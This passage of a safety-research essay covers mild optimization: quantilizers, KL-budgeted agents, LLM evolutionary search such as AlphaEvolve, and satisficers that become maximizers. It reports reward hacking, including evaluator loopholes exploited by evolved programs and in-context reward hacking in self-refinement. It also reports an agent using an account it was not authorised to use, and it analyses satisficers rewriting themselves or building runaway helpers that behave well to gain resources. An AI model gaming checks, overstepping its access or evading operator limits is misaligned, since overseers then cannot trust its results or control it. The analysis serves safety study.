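| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Fair draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilizing agent did much better than the others whenever there were at least two goals. With one goal and δ = 0.8, it did barely better than softmax. Both thresholds admit the same tiles, so the gap between 0.38 and 0.05 probably comes from how the agent explored or moved. The results also varied widely between runs. One draw determines the whole run, so an agent that draws the corrupt tile stays there until the end.

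Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested whole-policy quantilizing on three games with flawed scores. For each game, Carey ranked complete runs by human players according to the flawed score, then trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q.

| Game | Flawed score | What people wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | distance to the right | reach the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
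| Hopper | forward lean | stay up and move forward | leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | points in the game | points without trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three games, but so did plain imitation of all the human runs, which is a fairer baseline than the maximizer. In Hopper, imitating the top 1% of runs worked substantially better than imitating all of them, while imitating larger fractions made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the flawed score never understates how well a run went, so one could not have predicted from the theory where the method would help.

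Small samples may explain part of this. There were 3,835 recorded runs of Hopper but only 380 of Video Pinball, so the top hundredth of the pinball runs is about four games. The networks also only approximated the runs they learned from. This matters for the ratio bound because a network whose only input is the current situation can combine steps from different runs. Suppose that every run in the painter's top tenth contains exactly one of the six dangerous steps, with each step equally common. A network that learned to take each step one time in six, regardless of what it had done before, would take all six with probability (1/6)^6, or about 1 in 47,000. That is about twice what the whole-policy bound allows, even though none of the runs it learned from contains all six steps.

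### One budget for the whole sequence

One way to address the problem with repeated quantilizing is to give the agent a single budget of selection pressure for everything it does. This works in the six-step example, but the budget has to span the system's lifetime and be shared among any copies that could act together. Otherwise, an agent that does six separate jobs, each quantilized as a whole at q = 0.1, can take one dangerous step in each job and still make the catastrophe a million times as likely. A ratio bound of 10 spread over ten years of work allows about 0.0009 bits of selection pressure a day, so an operator will be tempted to renew the budget.

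A lifetime budget can also fail because the base distribution is a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximizes a flawed score while a KL budget keeps it close to a model of trusted humans. Training makes the model predict the humans well, so the KL divergence from the humans to the model is small, but an agent close to the model can still be far from the humans. If the humans never take some action and the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that copies the model exactly uses none of its budget, but the KL divergence from the agent to the humans is infinite.

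Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Each additional bit of program halves the weight. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the humans, and an event that has never happened, such as the date reaching 2050.
2. Build a twin hypothesis that makes the same predictions until that event, after which it predicts a policy with a nearly maximal score.
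3. The twin needs a longer program, because it has to describe the event, the score and a search for the policy. Call the extra length Δ bits. The twin then has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Both hypotheses predicted the same things before the event, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights.
5. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring policy a probability of at least 2^−Δ. Switching to it costs the agent at most Δ bits of KL divergence for the rest of its life.

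This holds even if the humans would never act that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

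The harm that can come from the imitator's uncertainty depends on the agent's kind of budget. Suppose that Δ is 20 and the imitator gives the switch a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. A KL budget of 20 bits lets the agent switch every time. A budget of 3.32 bits, the amount a 0.1-quantilizer uses, still lets it switch in about a fifth of its lives, because KL divergence is an average. A whole-policy quantilizer with q = 0.1 can switch at most ten times as often as the imitator, or about once in 100,000 lives. So the theorem is a much smaller problem for a quantilizer with a moderate q than for an agent with a KL budget. The quantilizer still inherits whatever probability the imitator wrongly gives to things that people would never do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a version of this worry about language models, that a model asked to write as a brilliant biologist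 might write as a deceptive AI posing as one, and that harder selection makes this more likely.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's part and also served as the base distribution. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) for a conversation of 256 tokens, and it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so rapidly exchanging empty messages was a reliable way to earn reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the agent broke off the normal conversation. After a few empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence.

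A budget of 10 nats corresponds to making something about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the same total budget, the divergence per token fell, but the silences became no rarer, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. They therefore advise developers to track the total divergence, not the divergence per token. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agents in 89%.

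The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use some of its budget to push a language model into a simple pattern and then stay there using little more. The theorem also needs high-scoring policies to be easy for the model to predict because they score highly. The experiment does not show this, since silence is a simple pattern whatever its score. Both budgets are also large by the standards of mild optimization, because a 0.1-quantilizer applied to the whole conversation would use only 2.3 nats.

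As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the humans that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 5%, 2% and zero, it gets zero. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the humans is among the plausible hypotheses, no action gets a higher probability than the humans give it. A KL budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the humans. The argument also applies to quantilizers. If a quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, it also makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the humans do.

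Requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might replace the set of hypotheses. But they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out the hypothesis that would have ruled out the disaster.

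## A language model inside a feedback or evolutionary loop

A retry loop draws every answer from the same distribution, regardless of earlier failures. Many current systems instead put earlier results into the model's next prompt, so that the model revises the best program so far or reads a critique before it writes again. The model's weights stay fixed, but the base distribution changes with every prompt. Such a loop can reach options that independent retries would almost never produce.

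### Twenty small improvements

Suppose a program needs 20 improvements, and an answer written from scratch contains each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that a single answer contains all 20 is one in 10^20. The best of 200 independent answers usually contains six or seven.

Suppose a loop shows the model the best program so far, and each draw adds the next missing improvement with probability 0.1. If the loop keeps every improvement, each one takes ten draws on average, and all 20 take about 200. Nearly every run finishes within 350 draws.

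Each step is as mild as a 0.1-quantilizer, which applies 3.32 bits of selection. But the factors multiply across steps, as they did for the agent that quantilized every action, so 20 steps apply 66.4 bits. Two hundred independent draws from the original distribution would apply at most log2(200), or 7.6 bits. The ratio bound of N for a loop capped at N tries doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every draw comes from the original distribution, and the last draws in this loop start from a program that already has 19 of the improvements.

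A weaker bound still holds if the chance of a harmful answer stays below ε on every draw, whatever the prompt contains. N draws then produce at least one harmful answer with probability at most N·ε. The operator needs the per-draw limit to hold even for prompts that the loop assembles, which may be very different from those in any safety test.

Feedback also narrows the gap between the best option a sampler can produce and the best option that exists. Redrawing without feedback will not find the unfading paint, but a loop that mixed pigments, measured how fast they faded and put the measurements in the next prompt might reach it through a series of ordinary steps.

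This result depends on the score reflecting partial progress. If the score stays at 0 until all 20 improvements are in place, it gives no basis for choosing which draws to keep, and reaching the target again takes about 10^20 draws. In intermediate cases, where the score rises only when a single draw adds g improvements together, each rise takes 10^g draws on average, and the whole run takes (20/g)·10^g.

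| Improvements needed for the score to rise (g) | Average number of draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 20 billion |
| 20 | 10^20 |

With a budget of a million draws, a loop can usually cross gaps of five improvements but not gaps of ten.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A million samples is roughly what FunSearch used, an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates. FunSearch then repeats three steps:

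1. Pick two programs from a store of earlier ones, favouring high scores.
2. Put them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and have the model write version 2.
3. Run the new program and score it. Discard it if it fails or gives an invalid result, and otherwise add it to the store.

FunSearch's first step is itself a temperature sampler. It groups stored programs that have the same scores and picks a group at a temperature that falls as the store fills up and then jumps back up. The store is divided into "islands" whose programs evolve independently. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island.

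The model writes plausible code, and a sampler with a positive temperature picks what it sees next. Together they improved on decades of human work, including on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points on a grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only four of 140 runs found one that large. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of the problem itself. They think it supplied varied programs, some marginally better than those in the store, and the evolutionary procedure turned these into discoveries. This process is close to the 20-improvement example.

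Google DeepMind's successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of code and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. The search program behind its matrix results took 15 successive changes to develop. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

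In most of the mathematical work, the candidates in the store were programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. Each program received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. A single call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of constructions. When a sampler writes optimizers, we can't tell how hard the finished system searches from how mildly the sampler samples.

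*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) has the strongest results among the 2026 successors considered here. The model writes three parts of a search program, one to make a starting point, one to improve it locally, and one to disturb it so that the search can escape a dead end. An outer program then alternates improvements and disturbances. On a problem about how far a function can overlap with itself (the second autocorrelation inequality), AlphaEvolve had raised the best known bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in 2025. By early 2026 the record was 0.96102, and ImprovEvolve raised it to 0.96258 after people scaled up the program it had evolved. It also found new best packings of 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons inside a larger one.

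*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a much simpler system, a single Python script that makes one model call per round and keeps only the best program found so far, much like the loop in the 20-improvement example. The paper reports ten new records on Packomania, an online list of the best known packings, at a total cost of $28.

### Removing the selection or the model

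Novikov and colleagues tested how much the loop contributes by running AlphaEvolve without it, giving the model the same initial program every time. With the same computing budget, results were significantly worse on both tasks they tried: the matrix problem and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Replacing the mixture of models with a single small one also worsened results on the matrix problem. They ran each setting three times, and none of the comparisons removed the language model entirely.

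Model quality matters less on easier problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. On one autocorrelation problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less. Running the cheapest model many times beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

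The main evidence against the importance of the loop comes from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). It compares three methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a $20 budget for each method on each problem. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, evolves programs in the usual way. Independent sampling generates each program separately and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, so it has feedback but doesn't select by score until the end. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

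The table gives four of the results. Higher is better in every row, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget than the others.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
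| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may account for some of the differences. The results do not conflict with the 20-improvement example, because a current model can write a complete numerical optimizer in one draw, and running that optimizer improves the solution. If one draw achieves most of the possible improvement, an outer loop can add little. The kissing number problem is the clearest exception in the table, and $20 was not enough for any method there, evolutionary or not.

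Changing the problem's formulation improved results more than changing the search method did. On one inequality, all the methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. People chose that formulation, as they do in AlphaEvolve.

### When the evaluator has a flaw

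A loop keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that raise it by accident. Suppose each draw in the 20-improvement example also has a 0.01 chance of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. By the same arithmetic as for false passes in a retry loop, one in 11 accepted changes is then a false improvement. A run that accepts 20 changes has an 85% chance of including at least one, and all later changes build on it.

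Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem's setup instead of real solutions. Some loopholes came from evaluators that check a global condition at only some points. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only on a grid, the search can settle on a function that is negative between grid points. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on a cheap language model's unreliable answers. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier is critical.

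In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies with gpt-5-mini, 40 times each for 200 rounds. One task was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator was flawed because it checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. The highest-scoring program from AdaEvolve, one of the strategies, scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277. The best program that scheduled all 100 scored 4,386.

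Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs did this. At that rate, a researcher who runs the loop once has a 5% chance of getting the exploit, and one who runs it 40 times and keeps the best result has an 87% chance. Choosing the best run is best-of-n sampling over whole loops instead of single answers, so it adds to the selection that already happens inside each loop. The flaw also rewards partial exploitation, since every dropped transaction can shorten the schedule. The best program from another strategy, OpenEvolve, dropped about 45 transactions in one of its three workloads, and it also outscored the program that didn't exploit the flaw.

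The problem is common in agents that optimize code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly revise programs using test results. The measured score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench (code for graphics processors) and 46.8% on ALE-Bench (algorithm design). These figures don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of a weak score, because programs sampled without feedback and selected by the same score might also fail often.

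### Reward hacking within one conversation

A loop can raise a flawed score even if nothing outside the model selects the better versions. Two experiments from 2024 showed this without any training, using models that are now several generations old. Researchers call the effect in-context reward hacking because the optimization happens through the text in the model's prompt.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both author and judge. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, then the author rewrote the essay. This happened five times, and each new version replaced the old one whether or not it was better. GPT-3.5 played both roles in some runs and GPT-4 in others. Three human readers with a background in the humanities scored each essay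 using the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off at a high value, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the gap was smaller and the readers' scores were rising by the end.

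Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds of the conversation the author and the judge could each see. When both saw one round, or both saw three, GPT-3.5's scores drifted away from the readers' scores, and the gap was wider with three. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role had more information than when both saw one.

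They suggest that author and judge make the same mistakes because both are the same model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to those of the human readers. The shared history therefore seems to matter more than the shared weights, so a simple precaution is to use a copy that has not seen the earlier drafts as the judge. But the study covers only 23 starting essays and one kind of writing, and this precaution may fail for a judge whose errors don't depend on the conversation.

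The other experiment, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, had a model revise tweets to make them more engaging. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, the experiment used simulated humans instead of a real audience, and the tweets became more toxic as they became more engaging. As with the seizure of the paint works, the score did not measure the harm. In the essay experiment, by contrast, the judge and the readers disagreed about the quality that the score was meant to measure.

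Alexander Pan's team distinguished refining an output, such as a tweet, from refining a policy, where feedback changes what an agent does next. For example, an agent paying a bill may get an error because the account is empty. A retry loop would try the same payment again, but an agent that reads the error might move money from another account that nobody told it to use. The error rules out the ordinary action, which makes unusual ones more likely even though no score has changed.

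### What slows these loops down

Many tasks lack a clear measure of partial progress, which the loop depends on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a score that measures the size of an improvement, and they exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score a partial proof. Sometimes a designer can find a score that reflects partial progress. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because it rises as the cylinders approach each other.

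A loop can also get stuck when its candidates become too similar. In a scheduling task called PRISM, the best of 40 runs of the strategy EvoX scored 26.256, barely above the average for a single run. AdaEvolve reached 26.788 with the same model and evaluator, so a better solution was available that every EvoX run missed. Oved and colleagues found that EvoX stopped improving on this task after 60 of the 200 rounds, and that further proposals would have been better used in new runs. FunSearch's islands are meant to keep candidates from becoming too similar. Georgiev and colleagues found that occasionally using a weaker model can also help, since its ideas are worse on average but more varied.

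Evaluating candidates can take more computing than generating them. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. If each evaluation runs on one machine, independent draws could all run at once and finish in 100 hours. In the 20-improvement example, each draw has to wait for the previous result, so 200 draws would take more than two years. Splitting each evaluation across many machines shortens the wait, but AlphaEvolve can't handle experiments that people must carry out by hand.

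Noisy evaluation takes less compute, but it can select candidates that scored well partly by luck. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design programs that answer competition mathematics questions through a series of model calls. They scored each candidate on only three passes over the questions. When they tested the winners ten times, the scores fell, and on new questions all the winners did worse than a simple majority vote.

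People still do much of the work of making a problem searchable. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Both estimates may be right, because the hours cover writing down a problem, while the months cover discovering what should be in it. Small hints can also help a great deal. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as its users told it what size was possible.

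### Was the model mild to begin with?

One objection is that these experiments did not start from a mild sampler. Companies train models such as GPT-4 and Gemini with reinforcement learning to write answers that score well, so the strong results might come from the models, with the loop only giving them more attempts.

This argument is most persuasive for the essays. Each version replaced the last regardless of its score, so the optimization pressure had to come from GPT-3.5's own tendency to act on feedback, which its training had encouraged. A model trained only to predict text might have ignored the judge. The experiment shows that a conversation can make that tendency work against the reader's interests, but it doesn't show that a loop makes a mild sampler strong.

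The objection is weaker for evolutionary search. FunSearch used Codey, a language model with further training on code but none on the problems it was solving, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the exact choice of model made little difference. The prompt also does some of the work. It lists two versions in order of quality, so even a model that only continues patterns has a reason to write a better third one. In AlphaEvolve the models had more training, but they had it with and without the loop, and they did worse without it. (Some newer systems do train on the target problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with one called TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights during the search and so resembles retraining on filtered samples.)

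Because the loop accumulates improvements, the model's starting probabilities also matter less. Suppose a weaker or more cautious model finds each of the 20 improvements with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1. The chance of writing the finished program from scratch in one draw falls from one in 10^20 to one in 10^60. The loop needs about 20,000 draws instead of 200, which is still well within FunSearch's sampling budget. Making the sampler milder would therefore protect an operator far less inside such a loop than for a single draw.

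## A satisficer that replaces itself with a maximizer

In the loops described so far, the extra optimization comes from outside the sampler, when a person, a program or a training run selects among its outputs. A system that can edit its own code or build other systems may instead become or build a stronger optimizer itself. The satisficer is the simplest case, because becoming a maximizer will often meet its threshold.

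### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an agent that values paperclips in proportion to their number and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because that gives an expected 9. A maximizer would go on making more. Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself. With U for the score, the argument runs as follows:

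1. The satisficer accepts any action that brings expected U up to the threshold.
2. A maximizer of U achieves at least as much expected U as a satisficer in the same position. At every decision the maximizer takes the option with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one.
3. So if the satisficer has a strategy that reaches the threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning into a maximizer, which can follow that strategy or a better one.
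4. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, turning into a maximizer is the easier route.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have found an exceptionally good way to stop them from replacing themselves with maximizers.

The second step assumes that the two agents have the same information and abilities. Armstrong also makes an exception for cases where other agents penalize maximizers. Such cases may be more common than they sound, since an operator who shuts down any system caught rewriting itself imposes such a penalty. If the maximizer would otherwise make ten paperclips, but has a 20% chance of being caught first and making none, switching yields an expected eight paperclips and misses the target. This deterrent works only if the operator can detect the change.

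The fourth step needs a further assumption about how a satisficer searches for acceptable options or chooses between them. A satisficer's rule divides options into acceptable and unacceptable ones and does not favour easy options over hard ones. The first three steps therefore show that the rule allows a satisficer to become a maximizer, but they do not establish the claim in Armstrong's title that it wants to.

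### A game show where the switch is necessary

A forum user called BruceyB replied with an example in which the satisficer has to switch. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10.

As a satisficer, Sally will take the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would turn down the 9, so its expected prize is (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the target. Sally's own rule therefore requires her to become a maximizer. Taking the 9 less often doesn't help. If she would take it with probability p, her expected prize is 9 − p/2, which is below 9 unless p is zero.

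Usually the rule permits the switch but doesn't require it. If the losing prize were 9 instead of 8, Sally could expect 9 as a satisficer and 9.5 as a maximizer. Both meet her target, so her rule gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

Even in the original game, Sally doesn't have to become a general maximizer. She could give herself a single instruction to refuse the first prize, or raise her target to 10 if she wins the toss. She could also choose a whole strategy before the game starts, and "refuse the first prize" is a strategy worth 9. Armstrong infers that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. One with limited computing power might still rewrite itself in case it couldn't work out every strategy in advance.

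One reply to Armstrong points out that a satisficer choosing strategies still differs from a maximizer whenever several strategies reach the threshold. In Sally's game only one does, because 9 is the highest possible expected prize, so any agent that insists on 9 has to play as a maximizer would. The example therefore depends on a very demanding target. Schmidtz (1992) similarly distinguishes satisficing from moderation in *Rationality within Reason*. For example, someone who will settle for nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer, but not a moderate one.

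### Reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable

Suppose the car painter accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance qualifies, however extreme it is, and so does building a maximizer to paint the car.

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls the satisficer reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It approves of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer, because it expects the maximizer's results to be good enough.

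Designers of mild optimizers need the mildness to be stable. Stability alone is not enough, since an agent that wants only paperclips also has a stable goal, because it expects a successor with other aims to make fewer of them. Sally's game also shows that a satisficer may not even be reflectively consistent. Before the toss, her rule does not allow her to stay as she is, unless it contains a clause that always permits doing nothing.

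A theorem in the forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* suggests that the problem extends well beyond satisficers. It covers any agent whose choice depends only on the lotteries on offer, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome of an action. The agent picks a successor, chance picks a situation, and the successor acts in it. If a candidate would produce the same results as the agent itself, a stable agent must pick it or another with equivalent results. According to the theorem, only expected-utility maximizers do this in every possible setup.

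The main step of the proof compares two setups that offer the agent the same list of lotteries. The candidate that behaves like the agent produces the first lottery in one setup and the second lottery in the other. Stability requires the agent to choose differently in the two setups, but an agent that looks only at the lotteries has to choose the same way in both. The rest of the proof shows that an agent can avoid all such conflicts only by maximizing expected utility, with a fixed order of tie-breakers.

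This is a demanding standard, since a real agent will face only a few of the setups that the theorem considers. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that examines what a successor is, and not just what results to expect from it. An agent banned from building maximizers is one example, and a quantilizer's base distribution also treats options differently even if they lead to the same results.

### Optimization in ordinary planning

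Writing such a ban is hard, as Armstrong acknowledges, because optimization can enter through steps that nobody would call self-modification. The painter might use a program that finds the cheapest paint, or install a thermostat that keeps the drying room at a set temperature. Each adds some optimization, and it isn't clear which steps a ban should cover. AlphaEvolve's language model, for example, didn't change its own weights, but it wrote programs that searched through millions of constructions.

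The agent's planning can also contain a maximizing step. Once a program has ranked its plans by score, it can take the top one as easily as a random good one. Suppose the painter has a threshold of 8 and, for convenience, checks the options in the pink-car table from the highest score down. The first acceptable option is to seize the paint works, so the painter makes the same choice as a maximizer while following the satisficer's rule exactly.

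### Putting the cap inside the score

Several replies to Armstrong argue that he defined satisficing badly. They say a satisficer should place no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, instead of accepting any plan with an expected total of at least 9. The table shows how much the choice of definition matters.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
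| 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10^101 with probability 10^−100, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10^−100 |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts all three plans. An agent with the capped score prefers the first plan and would not want to become a maximizer of the uncapped total, which would choose the third.

But the capped agent is already a maximizer of its own score. It has the same problem as the car painter whose score was capped at 1, because it can always slightly raise the probability that nine paperclips exist. Penalizing extra paperclips does not solve this, because an agent that wants exactly nine might take over the universe to build better ways of counting them. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that satisficers under one definition tend to become maximizers, and that satisficers under the other already are maximizers.

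### Stopping at the first adequate option

In Armstrong's argument, one of the satisficer's options is to replace itself with a maximizer. A satisficer that stops searching early might never consider that option. Schmidtz defines satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimizer keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out.

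Schmidtz argues that satisficing differs from optimizing that accounts for the time and effort of searching. An optimizer who accounts for these stops when the expected gain from looking further is no longer worth it. To judge that, the optimizer has to estimate how likely a better meal is and how much better it would be, while the satisficer only needs to know that the present meal is good enough.

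The protection this offers depends on the order in which the agent considers its options. Suppose the painter draws options from the base distribution in the pink-car table and takes the first that scores at least 8. This is a retry loop with a pass rate of 30%, so the painter sprays on two coats in 67% of runs, hires the paint shop in 30% and seizes the works in 3.3%. If becoming a maximizer were also acceptable and had a base probability of one in a million, the painter would do it in about 3.3 runs per million. Raising the threshold to 10 removes most of this protection, because the painter then rejects every ordinary option. An agent that considers the easiest plans first has little protection at any threshold if it can become a maximizer by deleting one line of code.

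An agent that subtracts a penalty for searching from its score may also stop before it considers the switch. However, it still maximizes the score minus the penalty, so it will keep searching whenever it expects the gain in score to exceed the added penalty.

Schmidtz argues that people have good reason to satisfice when they buy toothpaste or look for a house, because this leaves time for their other goals and makes their lives go better overall. Satisficing on small matters is part of how someone optimizes on a larger scale. An operator who sees a system settle for "good enough" on each task therefore can't conclude that the system as a whole is mild.

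### An agent that is already satisfied

A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replies that an agent that always expected this would never do anything. When its expected score is below the threshold, it needs an action that raises the score enough, and becoming a maximizer may be one. This applies to any satisficer that receives new tasks. The painter may be content with a finished pink car, but each new order requires another acceptable plan, and becoming a maximizer may be an option every time.

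A satisfied agent has no need to switch, as the objection says, but its rule neither forbids switching nor gives it a reason to remain a satisficer. Armstrong tried to design an agent that also cares about staying above its threshold in future, but could not get it to work. If the rule is that expected utility must never fall below the threshold, the agent can blind itself or turn itself off once it gets there, since it will then never receive evidence that lowers its expected utility.

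### A helper that keeps running

Another reply to Armstrong argues that the greater danger is a satisficer that builds a maximizer to help it. Building a machine that gathers as many resources as possible may be an easy way to reach a target. The machine keeps going after the satisficer has reached its target and stopped, unless someone has arranged for the machine to stop too.

This version of the argument makes weaker assumptions than Armstrong's. The agent doesn't need access to its own code, so a ban on self-modification won't prevent the problem, and the agent has no reason to care what the helper does after reaching the target. The helper doesn't have to be a maximizer either, since a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could do enormous damage without maximizing anything.

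The same commenter suggests limiting the time and resources available to such machines, so that people can review each session before allowing another. Other readers object that a limited machine would be less useful, and that a dangerous one might behave well during early sessions to get more resources. The limits would also have to cover anything the satisficer builds, which is the same difficulty a ban on maximizers faces.

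### Agents that aim for a band

If satisficers can become maximizers because a higher expected score is never worse for them, one remedy is to design agents that treat too high an expected score as worse. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, considers agents that aim for an expected score within a range, such as between 4 and 6. These agents are not ordinary maximizers of a different score, because the range applies to the average over all possible results, not to each result.

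In Armstrong's example, three actions give scores of 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one action, and the agent chooses between the other two. The table compares a maximizer's policy with one that suits the band-seeking agent.

| Actions left | Maximizer takes | Band-seeker takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 and 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average score | 8.3 | 5 |

The band-seeker chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These choices form a cycle, so no maximizer of any score would make them. Of the eight deterministic policies, only this one and its reverse have an average inside the band. If the agent became a maximizer of the original score, its average would fall outside the band.

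This doesn't make the design stable. With scores of 0, 5 and 10, the agent can wait to see which action disappears, then take the 5 if it is still available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But if the scores are 0, 4 and 11, an agent left with 0 and 4 cannot get above 4. It would have done better to commit before the removal to a circular policy like the one in the table, which still averages 5. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself in advance, though not as a maximizer. In the comments, Armstrong describes the design as highly unstable.

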